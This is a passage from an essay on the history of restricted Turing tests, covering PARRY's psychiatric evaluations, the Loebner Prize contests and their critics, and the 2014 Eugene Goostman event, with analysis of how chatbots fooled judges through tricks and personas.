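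The judges did, however, rate PARRY and the patients differently on some scales. Colby and Hilf had also asked psychiatrists to rate each answer on scales from 0 to 9. For PARRY itself, they mailed transcripts to another 400 psychiatrists and used twelve scales, with about 40 judges completing each. PARRY scored significantly higher than the patients for failing to understand language, thought disorder, bizarreness, anger, mistrust and suspiciousness. The patients scored higher for delusions. The differences on the other five scales, which included fear and depression, were not significant.

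Psychiatrists also rated random PARRY against patients on four of the scales. On one of these, signs of brain disease, they found no significant difference. On the other three random PARRY scored significantly higher, and the average ratings were:

| Scale | Patients | PARRY | Patients paired with random PARRY | Random PARRY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to understand language | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
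| Thought disorder | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Bizarreness | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

Colby and Hilf describe PARRY as lying between the patients and a program that picked its sentences at random, and as performing significantly better than that program. This is right for thought disorder and bizarreness, but on the first scale, the one closest to what a Turing test is about, they found no significant difference between PARRY and the random program. Either PARRY understood very little, or psychiatrists found it hard to tell from a transcript how much it had understood.

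The judges could see these differences but not identify the machine, partly for statistical reasons. Each judge gives only one yes-or-no answer, and half of those answers will be right by luck. A judge who rates every reply in two interviews supplies dozens of measurements, and averaging such ratings can reveal a difference too small for any one judge to be sure of.

The other reason is that a judge can notice an oddity without knowing what caused it. A psychiatrist who sees that the first transcript is more disordered than the second still has to decide whether disorder is a sign of a computer or of a severely ill patient, and in 1973 few people had any experience to go on. In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, Colby (1974) similarly wrote that nobody had worked out what distinguishes human behaviour in conversations by teletype, so "almost anything is accepted as being human".

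His group had already found in informal experiments that when a person joked, was sarcastic or otherwise broke the usual rules of conversation, ordinary judges could not tell that person from a program with little grasp of language. The choice of human witness, like the choice of topic, can therefore make a restricted test easier to pass. If the witness is too frightened or confused to answer normally, the judge has little to compare the program's answers with.

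Colby and Hilf argued for ratings mainly because they show the builder of a simulation where it needs improvement. In PARRY's case, that was mostly in understanding language. Useful tests, they wrote, "do not prove a model, they probe it". Learning that judges cannot identify the machine does not help the builder improve it. Even if the judges had identified it, the builder would not know what had given it away.

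The ratings also measured progress, which was slow. On a scale for understanding language, where higher scores were now better, a later version of PARRY scored 5.48, compared with 5.25 for its predecessor and 7.42 for patients. The later version had closed about a tenth of the gap between its predecessor and the patients. A yes-or-no test of the usual size would not have detected such a small improvement.

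Ratings also have a limitation, because someone has to choose the scales beforehand. Colby could do this because he was modelling one condition that psychiatrists already had a vocabulary for. But Turing's judge is supposed to be free to look for failings nobody has thought of. A programmer who knows the scales can also work on those and neglect everything else, just as one who knows the topic can.

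### The autistic typewriter

In 1974 Weizenbaum parodied this research, and Dennett retells the parody in his 1985 essay defending the unrestricted test. Weizenbaum announced a model of infantile autism that was cheap because it needed only an electric typewriter and no computer. Whatever the interviewer typed, the typewriter just hummed. In the parody, no expert could tell the resulting transcript from an interview with a real patient.

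The joke takes PARRY's finesse to its limit by choosing a role in which silence is in character. It is unfair to Colby's program, which at least had a theory behind its replies, but it is a good objection to his yes-or-no test. The results from Random PARRY had already supported much the same objection. The joke is also a problem for ratings, which Colby preferred. If the patient and the typewriter both say nothing, they will get the same score on any scale that measures speech. Ratings told PARRY apart from real patients only because the patients understood most of what the interviewers asked them.

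Colby's *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (September 1974) replied to critics without naming them. One criticism was that PARRY was a conjurer's trick. Colby answered that a model of a paranoid patient has to model being paranoid, being a patient and being a person. He thought PARRY did reasonably well at the first two but failed at the third because it knew too little. He added that asking judges which was the machine was not the right test of PARRY's adequacy.

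That is a considerable concession, because a Turing test is meant to assess the third of these and an interview about the patient's troubles mostly tests the first two. If PARRY could pass while failing as a person, restricting the test to one topic had removed the part that mattered to Turing.

Another criticism was that PARRY seemed paranoid only because its authors had written paranoid sentences for it. Colby called this "a weighty criticism", but replied that the program still has to choose the right sentence, and that choosing at random gave worse results, as the ratings for thought disorder showed. This reply partly defends the rules for fear, anger and mistrust, but PARRY also differed from the random program in matching keywords, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the theory. The reply doesn't defend the 1972 result, because the judges in that kind of test did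 not penalise random choice.

Colby agreed that stronger tests were needed and invited suggestions. He and his colleagues put the question to psychiatrists again in 1979. Yet the summary of *Modeling a paranoid mind* (Colby, 1981) returns to the simple argument that the simulation was successful, at least in its outward behaviour, because clinicians could not distinguish the program from a patient. The program was more elaborate by then, with one part to interpret the interviewer's language and another to decide how to respond, but this did not make the argument sound. After random PARRY, the argument also needed evidence that the judges could have identified a bad program.

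### Experts without questions

In their 1972 report, Colby and Hilf suggested that the ideal judges would be experts in both psychiatry and computer science, and would hold the interviews themselves. They admitted that PARRY "would not pass such a stringent test". A year later they were less certain of the outcome, and argued that arranging enough interviews would take more effort than the information was worth. They may have been right if the aim was to improve the program, but this was the information that mattered for understanding what a pass means.

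Much of a computer scientist's expertise with programs lies in knowing what to ask them. The 1971 paper lists several of PARRY's weaknesses: sentences with more than one clause could confuse it, it usually failed to recognise a request to do something, and it depended on the interviewer using words its authors had anticipated. An interviewer who knew this could have asked the patient to type his name backwards. PARRY would have changed the subject or asked a suspicious question, and so might a real patient. But the interviewer could then have explained the request, reworded it and tried another equally harmless one. A real patient who kept refusing would eventually have refused in terms related to the request, which PARRY could not do.

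A computer scientist reading the transcript afterwards could do none of this. The questions came from psychiatrists trying to make a diagnosis, and PARRY had been designed to handle such questions. The computer scientist could only hope that a question had exposed a weakness by accident, and then had to decide whether the odd answer came from a program or from paranoia. It is therefore not surprising that computer scientists did no better than psychiatrists.

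The experts' knowledge was still of some use, since psychiatrists' ratings of thought disorder and bizarreness separated PARRY from both the patients and the random program. A trained reader can make those ratings from a transcript without having asked the questions. Finding the machine is more like Turing's oral examination, which depends on follow-up questions.

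## The Loebner contests of 1991 to 1994, with fixed topics and no trick questions

The first contest for the Loebner Prize took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. The ten judges were members of the public who asked their own questions at terminals, whereas Colby's computer scientists had to look for the machine in transcripts of other people's questions. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, had promised $100,000 for the first program to pass an unrestricted Turing test and, until then, a small annual prize for the most human-like entry. From 1991 to 1994 the judges had to keep to a fixed topic at each terminal and could not ask trick questions.

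### Protecting the programs

Loebner suggested the contest in 1985 to a friend, the psychologist Robert Epstein, who later directed the first one. Epstein's account in *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009) describes the nearly two years that a committee spent planning it. Dennett chaired the committee by the time of the contest, and its members included Weizenbaum and the philosopher W. V. Quine. The committee expected an open-ended test to be a disaster, because programs handled language crudely and a judge who could ask about anything would soon find something the programs did not know. The hosts gave the public a similar explanation in The Computer Museum's *Turing Test Round One* (1991), saying that one subject per conversation would "give the computer a better chance".

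So the committee did not restrict the test to stop people from gaming it. It wanted the programs to last long enough for a contest to be worth holding. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, describes the two main rules:

- Each terminal had a label with one topic, and both the judge and the hidden party had to stay on it. Entrants chose the topics for their own programs.
- Judges could not use "trickery or guile". They had to respond naturally, "as they would in a conversation with another person".

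The topics also had to be ordinary, because the committee thought judges would easily recognise a program that specialised in moon rocks. Referees, including Shieber, watched the judges and the human witnesses to make sure they followed the rules.

The committee wanted judges who knew little about computers, so it advertised in newspapers for people who could type. Seibel (1992), in *Turing Test, Etc*, reports that forty people replied. At their interviews they chatted with ELIZA on a laptop with no wires connecting it to anything, and over half of them then said they had been talking to a human. The organisers in Boston had in effect made the same check before the contest that Jones and Bergen later made with ELIZA, to see whether their judges could recognise a weak machine.

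As Shieber points out, Dennett's 1985 essay had warned that "tacit restrictions on the lines of questioning" lead people to overestimate programs. Dennett seems to have reconciled this warning with chairing the committee by claiming very little for the restricted test, which he called a warm-up. He reserved the title of "a thinking thing" for a computer that passed the unrestricted test.

### The first contest

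The committee had planned for six programs and four human witnesses, with about fifteen minutes for each conversation, but the rented equipment failed on the day. After almost two hours of attempted repairs, the committee went ahead with only two human witnesses and cut the conversations short to meet the journalists' deadlines.

Shieber says the new length was about seven minutes, but Epstein recalls about 13 and Seibel says 14. The timestamps on the published extracts run from 1:11 to 2:55, which would allow about 13 minutes for each of the eight terminals. Unless the judges took long breaks, the longer figures are probably closer to the truth.

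Each judge ranked the eight terminals from least to most human, then drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people. The ranking decided the prize, and the line was only for information. Epstein liked this method because it guaranteed a winner every year and still recorded each judge's mistakes. It also let the committee define a pass as a program's median rank being equal to or higher than a human witness's.

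No program met the standard, and both people finished ahead of all six programs. But the judges placed programs on the human side of the line eight times out of sixty chances. Five of those eight verdicts went to the winning program, Joseph Weintraub's, which had "whimsical conversation" as its declared topic. Kenneth and Peter Colby's program about troubled relationships received two. The last went to a program that played a seven-year-old girl and offered to discuss school. The programs for burgundy wines, dry martinis and small talk received none.

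Weintraub's program fooled five judges in ten, more than the three in ten Turing forecast in 1950, and he advertised it as the "first to pass the Turing Test". He stopped after Dennett, on behalf of the committee, threatened to sue him.

The loss of two human witnesses had made mistakes more likely. The judges knew only that at least two of the terminals were human and at least two were programs. With only two people left, a judge who mistook one of them for a program had to label a program as human to follow the instructions. Shieber thought this might account for one or two of the eight mistakes. Epstein answered that it could have happened in only two cases, which is consistent with Shieber's estimate, and added that two of the judges had ignored the instructions and counted just one terminal as human. That leaves at least six mistakes to explain in some other way.

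Some judges also mistook Cynthia Clay, a writer who answered questions about Shakespeare's plays, for a machine. Seibel and a 1992 message from Epstein, quoted by Shieber, put the number of judges at two, but three is better supported. Shieber, Discover (1992) and Epstein's published account all say three, and Epstein's account identifies three judges, numbers 1, 5 and 10, who ranked Clay below at least one program. Seibel also reports that Clay was ranked the most human of all, but Shieber and Epstein give first place to the other witness, Lisette Gozo, who discussed women's clothing.

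One judge explained that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Clay often quoted long passages word for word, and her messages appeared all at once, whereas Weintraub's program typed letter by letter. The topic rule may also have contributed, because someone allowed to talk only about Shakespeare can easily resemble a reference book. A judge who was free to ask Clay about her lunch might have quickly recognized her as human.

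The audience did much better than the judges. Epstein collected forms from 77 people who had watched the conversations on large screens, and only five of them labelled Weintraub's program human. Those who claimed to be experts in computer science did no better than the rest, so the judges' lack of expertise cannot fully explain their mistakes. Epstein suggests that audience members benefited from being able to talk to one another, which the judges could not do. They may also have noticed a program's habits more easily because they didn't have to keep up a conversation themselves.

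### A topic that excused every answer

Weintraub's entry was a version of PC Therapist, a program he sold to people who wanted to let off steam. It combined thousands of stored jokes and quotations with rules, much like DOCTOR's, for rewording the user's sentences as replies. When one judge said they were ready for some fun and asked for a joke to lift the clouds, the program replied with a stock remark about the weather. It then asked why the judge needed to tell it "now you think you're ready for some fun", repeating the judge's sentence with the pronouns changed.

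Shieber thought that Weintraub had found a loophole in the rules and deserved to win for it. Whimsical conversation is a style rather than a topic. A program about wine fails at its subject if it gives an irrelevant answer, but a judge expects irrelevance from a program whose terminal is labelled as whimsical. When one of its stock remarks happens to fit, the judge can take it for wit. Shieber coined the name "PARRY's finesse" for this strategy. Epstein similarly compared the program to a jester, and conceded that it "may have won for the wrong reasons".

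The transcripts show judges making these excuses. Judge 6 wrote that he or she could not understand a question, and the program repeated the whole sentence with "How do you know" in front of it. The judge asked, "Are you repeating me just for laughs?" When Judge 10 complained that the program was being difficult, it replied with a garbled copy of the complaint, followed by a pun about computing. Judge 10 still ranked the program above both humans.

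At the press conference afterwards, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber pointed out that this broke the rule against trickery, and the referees had discussed that technique the night before. Weintraub then proposed asking the same question several times, which also broke the rule.

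Shieber concludes that the choice of topic alone made the entry "unfalsifiable". This is a little too strong, since five of the ten judges, including Judge 6, classified it as a machine. The topic meant that judges could not treat irrelevant replies as evidence of a machine, but it did not entirely hide the echoing. The rule against trickery mattered more for the echoes, because judges could notice one that happened to occur but could not try to produce one. This made it much harder for them to test whether the entry was a machine.

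Weintraub's program also typed slowly, which gave judges fewer chances to notice anything wrong, much as a shorter time limit would. It made typing errors and went back to correct them, and six of its replies in the published extracts came an average of one minute after the judge's message. Judge 6 needed more than five minutes to put four messages to it. Another judge put five questions to the dry-martini program in 82 seconds, and it soon repeated its evasions ("I really can't say. Oh well."). Human typing was hard to imitate, though. Seibel describes a rival program that made a typing error, backed up, and typed the correction about ten times faster than any human could.

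Most of the programs could not answer questions sensibly, even on the topics their authors had chosen. The martini program could not answer a question about what gin is made of. The program playing a seven-year-old girl, when a judge asked it to talk about maths, replied "Acts are the way we make changes". Only one judge gave it the benefit of the doubt because of the girl's age, so a role that excuses poor answers was not enough by itself. Still, all eight "human" verdicts went to programs playing a jester, a partner in a discussion of unhappy relationships and a child, and none went to the programs presented as knowledgeable about wine and gin, which suggests that the role may have helped.

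### The next three contests

The committee worried about whimsy as a topic, and in 1992 it favoured programs with clear subjects. Three programs took part that December, down from six. Weintraub won again, this time with the topic of men versus women.

The third contest, in San Diego in December 1993, had eight journalists as judges, who each talked to every terminal twice, for ten minutes and then for eight. Weintraub's program, which now discussed whether one should be liberal or conservative, won for the third time. In extracts printed by Education Week (1994), a judge asked it whether conservatives care about people, and it replied with an old joke about a liberal who had been mugged. When the judge complained that it had not answered the question, it produced another jibe about conservatives. Weintraub's new topics were real subjects, but people joke about both, so his stock of one-liners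 could still pass for conversation.

The other two programs used the rules in different ways. One, on bad marriages, told the judge that it was a psychoanalyst and the judge was its patient, as in DOCTOR. When the judge asked how often it had been married, it answered, "According to the rules, I can't tell you anything personal about myself". The judge could not easily object, because the contest did have rules. The program finished second of the three.

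The other, by Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University, talked about pets, mostly cats. Its prepared lines on cats were rather good. But when the judge asked whether snakes had any value as pets, it compared cats with dogs. It replied that it knew nothing about miniature schnauzers, and when the judge asked more generally which animals have worth, it replied only "Go on".

The judges' most striking mistakes in 1993 were taking people for programs. Five of the eight judges took a person who discussed abortion for a program, and two did so with a person who discussed martial arts. These were seven wrong verdicts out of forty on the five human witnesses. The published results mention no judge who took a program for a person. According to Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994), one judge rated Weintraub's program more human than both misjudged witnesses.

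The witness's answers misled the judges in the abortion conversation. They were short and agreed with whatever the judge had just said. The witness also claimed to be pro-life, but later admitted to being pro-choice and having lied for the sake of a good argument. A judge could easily mistake such contradictions for those of a program that forgets its earlier replies. As with Clay, the judge could not change the subject to check.

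In 1994, in the last contest with fixed topics, Thomas Whalen broke Weintraub's run with a program that talked about sex.

### Shieber's case against the contest

Shieber argued that no change to the rules could have made a contest like this one useful. An unrestricted test was far beyond any program of the time, but a test that programs could do well in would reward tricks and would no longer show what Turing's test was meant to show.

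He starts from the inference from a pass to intelligence, which fails if the judges may ask about only one topic and may not probe. In 1991, for example, half the judges took Weintraub's program for a person, though it plainly did not understand what they typed. Doug Lenat, an AI researcher who was trying to give a computer common sense, told Discover that the more one restricts the question, "the harder it is to tell if something is actually intelligent".

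Even on Moor's more modest view that a pass is inductive evidence, fooling half the judges under these rules was very weak evidence, because a poor program had done it.

Shieber also doubted that anyone could apply the rules consistently. The referees tried to define natural conversation as whatever one might say to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. Suppose the topic is Washington, DC:

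- "Are there any zoos in Washington?" is a natural question for a first-time visitor.
- "Is Washington bigger than a breadbasket?" is clearly a trick.
- "Are there any dogs in Washington?" is odd, but "Are there many dogs in Washington?" sounds better.
- "Are there many marmosets in Washington?" is odd again, but becomes acceptable if one asks about the Washington zoo.

The topic rule was also hard to apply to the marmosets, since one referee thought that a question about them was no longer about the city. The committee had the same trouble with clothing. Epstein recalls that its members were still debating such cases the evening before the contest. They discussed, for example, whether a judge could ask what Michael Jordan wears, which might be a sly way to find out whether the hidden party knew about basketball.

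During the contest, a judge asked Clay why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". The referees behind her were unsure whether to allow the question. Clay answered "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare.

The vagueness caused little disruption in practice, since Shieber himself says the referees were hardly needed. The more serious problem is that the questions that might break the rules are often the most revealing. To answer the one about Cuomo, Clay had to connect a character in a play with a politician's reputation, which a program with a store of facts about Shakespeare would probably have failed to do. A judge who wanted to be sure of obeying the rules would not have asked that question.

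Shieber also distinguishes a domain, which is a subject area, from a task, which is something to be done. Finance is a domain, and withdrawing money from a bank account is a task within it that machines already performed. Taking dictation of a request to transfer funds belongs to the same domain, but in the early 1990s only people could do it reliably. Shieber compares limiting the domain alone to asking Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of calculating machines, for a machine that multiplies only even numbers, which would be no easier to build than one that multiplies any numbers.

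The Loebner committee restricted the topics, but the task was still conversation. A judge talking about martinis could use any construction in English, refer back to an earlier remark, or draw on common knowledge about bars and hangovers. The topic rule therefore did little for programs that tried to answer questions, though it did help programmers who wrote remarks in advance, as the pets program shows. The committee had made deception easier without making understanding much easier, which is roughly the reverse of what a fair restriction would do.

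Finally, Shieber compares the contest with prizes for human-powered flight. In 1959 the industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for flying a half-mile figure of eight, and a team won it in 1977 with an aircraft called the Gossamer Condor. That prize worked because the science already existed and only the engineering remained. Shieber imagines another prize, founded in 1492, in Leonardo da Vinci's time, for each year's highest human-powered flight. A clever man wins it with springs on his shoes. His rivals have only a year before the next contest, too little time to invent the aerofoil, so they build bigger springs. Twenty-five years later the head of the committee announces that the field has made little progress.

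The announcement is a dig at Epstein, who had said after the 1991 contest that little had changed in the twenty-five years since ELIZA. Shieber replied that researchers had made progress on the underlying problems, but that an annual contest could not measure it. When Weintraub won again in 1992, Shieber added a postscript: "Bigger springs had prevailed." The 1993 result also fits the analogy.

But Shieber concludes more broadly that any behavioural test within reach of the technology of the day must reward tricks and be scientifically uninteresting. As evidence he cites a series of conferences, sponsored by the American government, that tested programs on restricted language tasks. Entrants were turning from sophisticated analysis of language to keyword-spotting and templates. This seems less damaging than the Loebner results, because a program that transcribes a request correctly by crude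 methods has still done the task, and we learn that the task needed less understanding than we thought. In an imitation contest, crude methods succeed by persuading a judge that the program understands when it does not.

### What Loebner, Epstein and Dennett said for it

Loebner replied in the same issue of the journal that his main purpose was to develop the Turing test itself, which people had discussed for decades without running it. He took the word "lessons" in Shieber's title as proof that the contest advanced the study of the test.

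This reply is partly right, because the planning did expose questions that Turing had left open. Epstein describes months of work on how to score the judges' opinions, whether programs might imitate typing errors, and how to match each program with a comparable human witness. The committee gave up on the matching and had every judge compare all the terminals. Shieber considered the main lesson, that the rules would reward simple tricks, entirely predictable. But the committee accepted "whimsical conversation" as a topic even though its members included Dennett and Weizenbaum, who understood such tricks as well as anyone.

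Loebner also wanted to advance AI, but here his case is weaker. He insisted on awarding a prize every year, whatever the quality of the entries, so that people could work towards distant goals knowing there would always be another contest. He hoped that primitive winners would encourage others to enter. But the number of programs fell by half in the second year and did not recover in the third, while Weintraub kept winning with much the same methods. Three years is a short time in which to make a fundamental advance, but a guaranteed annual prize also rewards methods that don't lead to one.

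Loebner didn't object to the springs. He suggested that an early effort to fly with them might have led to a better theory of elasticity and better coaches. Research sometimes has unexpected benefits, but that would be an argument for almost any prize, and the tricks that won in Boston, such as stored jokes and simulated typing errors, had no obvious use elsewhere.

Epstein defended the restrictions as temporary. The committee considered holding an open-ended test perhaps every fifth year, and Quine told The Harvard Crimson (1991) that the plan was a yearly competition "approaching the ideal limit of what really would fool people". He also predicted that nobody would be fooled the first time.

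Starting with an easy test and making it harder is a sensible way to measure progress if the easy version requires a little of the same skill as the hard one. A program that could really discuss wine might have been a start. Weintraub's program hardly used its topic, so it contained no knowledge of one subject that he could extend to two or three. For the same reason, dropping the topic rule would not necessarily make it do worse.

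Dennett told Shieber that people would not learn much about AI from the contest for a long time, though it might meanwhile reveal "some non-negligible things about social psychology". Epstein came to a similar view, writing that the results reflected the judges' failings as much as the computers'.

The results partly support Dennett. Few people would have guessed that a woman could seem mechanical because she knew her subject too well. Shieber objected that the contest was not a controlled experiment, which limits what anyone can learn from such surprises. Clay was an expert who quoted at length and sent her messages in bursts. One judge mentioned her knowledge, but an experimenter would have to vary these features separately to find out how much each mattered. Epstein and a student tried to predict the judges' rankings from the word length, sentence length and readability scores of the conversations,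 but none of these measures worked.

Dennett eventually concluded that the rules had to change. In Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003), he describes a revision that he and a colleague, Danny Bobrow, modelled on the compulsory figures ice skaters once had to perform before their free programme. Programs would first have faced dull but revealing exercises, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or supplying the unstated premise of an argument. Only those that did well would have gone on to entertain the judges. Loebner rejected the revision, and Dennett resigned.

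The Salon article described the proposal as snobbery, meant to exclude hobbyists in favour of the big laboratories. Dennett had written that it would get rid of most hobbyists, but his reason was that a serious team would not enter a contest in which a program that took little effort to write could beat years of work because the rules never tested the competitors hard. He compared it to entering a Ferrari in a race down a mountain that the first car over the cliff would win. His exercises would have restricted the judges even further, since someone else would have chosen the opening questions. Unlike the rules on topics and trickery, they would also have required the programs to answer.

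## Open topics and short conversations: the later Loebner contests and Eugene Goostman

In 1995 the Loebner contest dropped its topic rule and its ban on trick questions, so judges could raise any subject or type gibberish. Hutchens (1996), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, reports that the programs did considerably worse than in earlier years. But all the judges now came from the computer industry, and most were computer journalists, so we can't tell how much of the decline was due to open topics and how much to judges who knew what to ask.

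The programs' ranking is easier to interpret, because they all faced the same judges. Joseph Weintraub, who had won the first three contests with a program full of stored jokes, won again. He beat Thomas Whalen, the 1994 winner, who had thought hard about the new rules.

Whalen invented a character with little to talk about, a university cleaner who hardly read and missed prime-time television because he worked nights. The cleaner's boss suspected him of stealing a radio. The program brought this up as soon as it could, in the hope that judges would ask about it, and Whalen had written answers to the likely questions. The program did well while a judge stayed with the story. But after the cleaner complained of a bad stomach, one judge asked "are you taking pepto?", a stomach medicine, and the program replied, "Of course not. I never stole nothing in my life", presumably because it had connected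 "taking" with theft. It then called the judge an asshole, and when the judge objected, it could only print "Huh?" and "Beats me".

Whalen found that judges were reluctant to discuss a topic the program had raised and disliked "I don't know" more than an irrelevant reply. This helped Weintraub's program, whose jokes had never depended on the topic. When a judge asked it who Muddy Waters was, it said that people who drink only water and walk everywhere live much longer than they want to. Removing the topic rule hurt Whalen's program, which needed to control the subject, more than it hurt Weintraub's.

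### A winning program written in a month

Jason Hutchens, a programmer from Perth, Australia, thought the contest was badly designed. To demonstrate this, he gave himself only the month of February 1996 to write a program that could beat programs others had been working on for years. His program, HeX, won that year's prize.

Hutchens started by reading the transcripts of earlier contests. Most of the judges' questions began with a word such as "what", "where" or "why", and the biggest giveaway was a program's habit of repeating itself word for word. He also read an article by a human witness who had come first in 1994 and put his success down to being irritable and openly rude. Hutchens gave HeX a personality based on his own and a large stock of replies. For each sentence from the judge, it tries the following:

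1. It looks for keywords and prints a prepared answer that it has not yet used.
2. If it has none, it checks for common tricks, such as sums and nonsense words, and replies with a joke.
3. If it finds no trick, it generates a sentence by stringing together words that often follow one another in its sample texts. It uses the sentence only if it meets certain conditions, such as containing at least two keywords.
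4. Otherwise it rewords the judge's sentence as an evasion, using one of hundreds of templates. "What is a glooble?" might produce "I don't know what a glooble is".
5. If all this fails, it accuses the judge of bad grammar or something similar.

HeX also changes the subject from time to time, always to one for which Hutchens had written answers.

Trick questions are less useful to the judges than one might expect, because Hutchens could prepare for tricks he had seen in old transcripts, just as earlier entrants had prepared for questions about their topics. Michael Mauldin, whose 1993 entry talked about pets, had dealt with another trick, asking the same question repeatedly. He had spent four years developing his program, Julia, through conversations with players of online text games, though its method of matching words was hardly more complicated than ELIZA's. When a player kept asking who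 someone called Fuzzy was, Julia said first that he was its Amway representative, then that it didn't know and just followed him around, and then that he was the world's third greatest hacker.

An open topic therefore stops prepared answers from working only if the judge's questions are hard to predict. Hutchens knew that strangers tend to begin with their names, where they live and the weather, so he wrote plenty of small talk. Even when judges can ask about anything, a question about the weather is on one of the few subjects every program is ready for.

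Jokes, evasions and rudeness work on any topic, but they become less convincing as a conversation goes on. In a sample conversation, a user asked HeX what it did, and it replied, "Well, I know what I do, but I refuse to tell you!" The user asked why, and HeX asked whether there had to be a reason. A judge could mistake HeX for an unfriendly Australian for a few minutes. Over half an hour, the judge would notice that none of its answers required understanding the question, and HeX would start to run out of unused replies. Hutchens himself objected that judges might not have enough time to reach a confident decision.

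He also objected that judges could watch each message as the hidden party typed it. To have a chance of winning, he had to simulate typing speed, pauses for thought and mistakes, none of which has much to do with conversation. In 2017 the organisers finally began to deliver each message whole, which made most of the simulated typing pointless without restricting the judges' questions.

### From five minutes to twenty-five

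When Loebner rejected Dennett's compulsory language exercises, Dennett and the rest of the prize committee "resigned en masse", as Loebner (2001) recalled in an email. Loebner then added a rule that the winner of the $100,000 prize must also handle sound and pictures. Hutchens complained that no existing program could come close to this, so the rule removed the main incentive to enter.

The contest also offered $25,000 for success in text alone, but nobody ever won it. Winning it in 2001 would have required convincing half the judges, according to jeffy124 in *ALICE Takes Medal At AI Competition*. ALICE, the best program that year, fell short and received the smaller annual prize.

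Something like Dennett's exercises returned later in the qualifying rounds. In 2007, for example, Loebner asked the programs what a hammer is for and whether a train or a plane is faster, and tested whether they remembered earlier parts of the conversation. But the programs didn't need to answer intelligently to qualify for the contest.

The time limit changed repeatedly. In 2003 judges had five minutes with each hidden party, and from 2004 to 2007 they had at least 20 minutes for a program and a human witness together. In 2008 and 2009 they had only five minutes for both, and from 2010 they had 25 minutes. The table compares two of these open contests with two earlier contests and with a separate event at the Royal Society in London in 2014.

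| Event | Topics | Time | Judges | Judges who took the most successful program for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner 1991 | Fixed | About 7 to 14 minutes per hidden party | 10 members of the public | 5 of 10 |
| Loebner 1993 | Fixed | 18 minutes per hidden party, in two parts | 8 journalists | None reported |
| Loebner 2008 | Open | 5 minutes for two hidden parties | 12, including a journalist | 3 of 12 |
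| Loebner 2010 | Open | 25 minutes for two hidden parties | 4 engineers and computer scientists | 1 of 4 |
| Royal Society 2014 | Open | 5 minutes for two hidden parties | 30 people of varied backgrounds | 6 of 30, with 4 more unsure |

The 2008 and 2010 contests can't show whether the extra twenty minutes made a difference. The most successful program fooled a quarter of the judges in both years, but the judges, the human witnesses and most of the programs were different. Four judges are also far too few, since a 95% confidence interval for one success in four runs from about 1% to 81%.

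In 2008, Elbot fooled three judges, and two other programs fooled one each. A journalist from The Times made two of these five mistakes, misjudging both Elbot and a program called Eugene Goostman.

Only one judge in 2010 mistook a program for the person, and good conversation had little to do with it. The program was Suzette, whose owner, writing as skwilcox in *Chatbot Suzette Wins 20th Annual Loebner Prize, Fools One Judge*, thought that 25 minutes left the programs no real chance. In its first round, Suzette developed a fault and repeated whatever the judge typed. In its third, the judge kept asking who it would vote for as governor of California. Suzette had no useful answer, and its replies became irritated, then angry, then bored, until it threatened to hang up. But the human witness in that round was vague and confusing, so the judge decided that Suzette was the person, and that vote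 turned a tie for second place into a win.

Suzette had also easily led the qualifying round, scoring 11 points on general knowledge questions to its nearest rival's 7.5, so the better program may well have won. But the judges' votes are poor evidence of that, because the deciding vote depended on an unhelpful witness and on a program whose bad temper looked human, as PARRY's had.

The contest kept its traditional form until 2018. In 2019, its final year, members of the public chatted with 17 programs, knowing that they were programs. There were no human witnesses, so it was no longer a Turing test.

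### Eugene Goostman

After the Royal Society event on 6 and 7 June 2014, Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. In the announcement, quoted in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2014), he stressed that the conversations were "unrestricted". The machine was Eugene Goostman, a chatbot by Vladimir Veselov and his team that plays a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine.

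Warwick and Shah (2015) report in *Can machines think?* that each of the 30 judges played five games, one with each of five programs, and met a different human witness each time. The two conversations in a game ran side by side on the judge's screen for five minutes in all. Judges could ask anything but had to be polite because some witnesses might be children. They knew that one hidden party was a machine and the other a person, but they could still mark each as human, machine or unsure.

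The figure of 33% comes from the ten judges who did not mark Eugene as a machine. Six of them called it human and four were unsure. Four of the six also called the witness human, although they knew that the two could not both be human. Only two judges said that Eugene was the person and the witness the machine.

We can estimate how Eugene would have done if the judges had been forced to choose, as in later three-party tests. Three judges rated Eugene as more likely to be human than the witness, though one of them was unsure about Eugene and called the witness a machine. Seven gave both parties the same verdict, and the other twenty favoured the witness. If we split the seven equally, Eugene wins 6.5 games out of 30, or about 22%, which is well below 50%. ELIZA scored about the same with Jones and Bergen's judges, but the comparison is only rough because the judges and witnesses were different.

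Warwick and Shah published all ten conversations in which Eugene succeeded, so we can see how it did so. The judges sent it four to nine messages each, just under six on average. Eugene asked where the judge came from in all ten conversations, and also asked about the judge's job in seven. It often used almost the same words, such as "And I forgot to ask you where you are from". Anyone reading the transcripts together will notice the repetition, but a judge who met Eugene once, for half of a five-minute test, saw an ordinary question. At the same rate, a 25-minute game would contain about thirty messages to Eugene, and Eugene would have needed many more such questions.

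The persona makes it easier to excuse weak replies that the questions do not hide. When one judge remarked that Ukraine was in the news a lot, Eugene said it had "dropped out of news with all this competition". That reply is easier to believe from a boy, who might well not follow the news, than from an adult from Odessa. When another judge asked its weight, Eugene said its grandfather had taught it not to give out information about itself. The boy is also supposed to be foreign, which accounts for sentences such as "Where do you came from, by the way?" and for failures to follow what the judge typed.

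Warwick and Shah answer, correctly, that Eugene did not reveal the basis of its character in most of these conversations. It mentioned Ukraine in two and being a boy in two others. But broken English can suggest a foreigner even if Eugene doesn't say it is one, and four of the six judges who called Eugene human took it for a non-native speaker. One of the other two thought it was an adult native speaker, so the persona can't explain every judge's mistake.

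The judges also made little use of their freedom. None of the ten asked Eugene a simple question of general knowledge or common sense. One judge did ask the human witness, "How many left hands do you have?" The witness replied, "The same as right hands, and how about you?" The judge decided that this witness was a machine and was unsure about Eugene.

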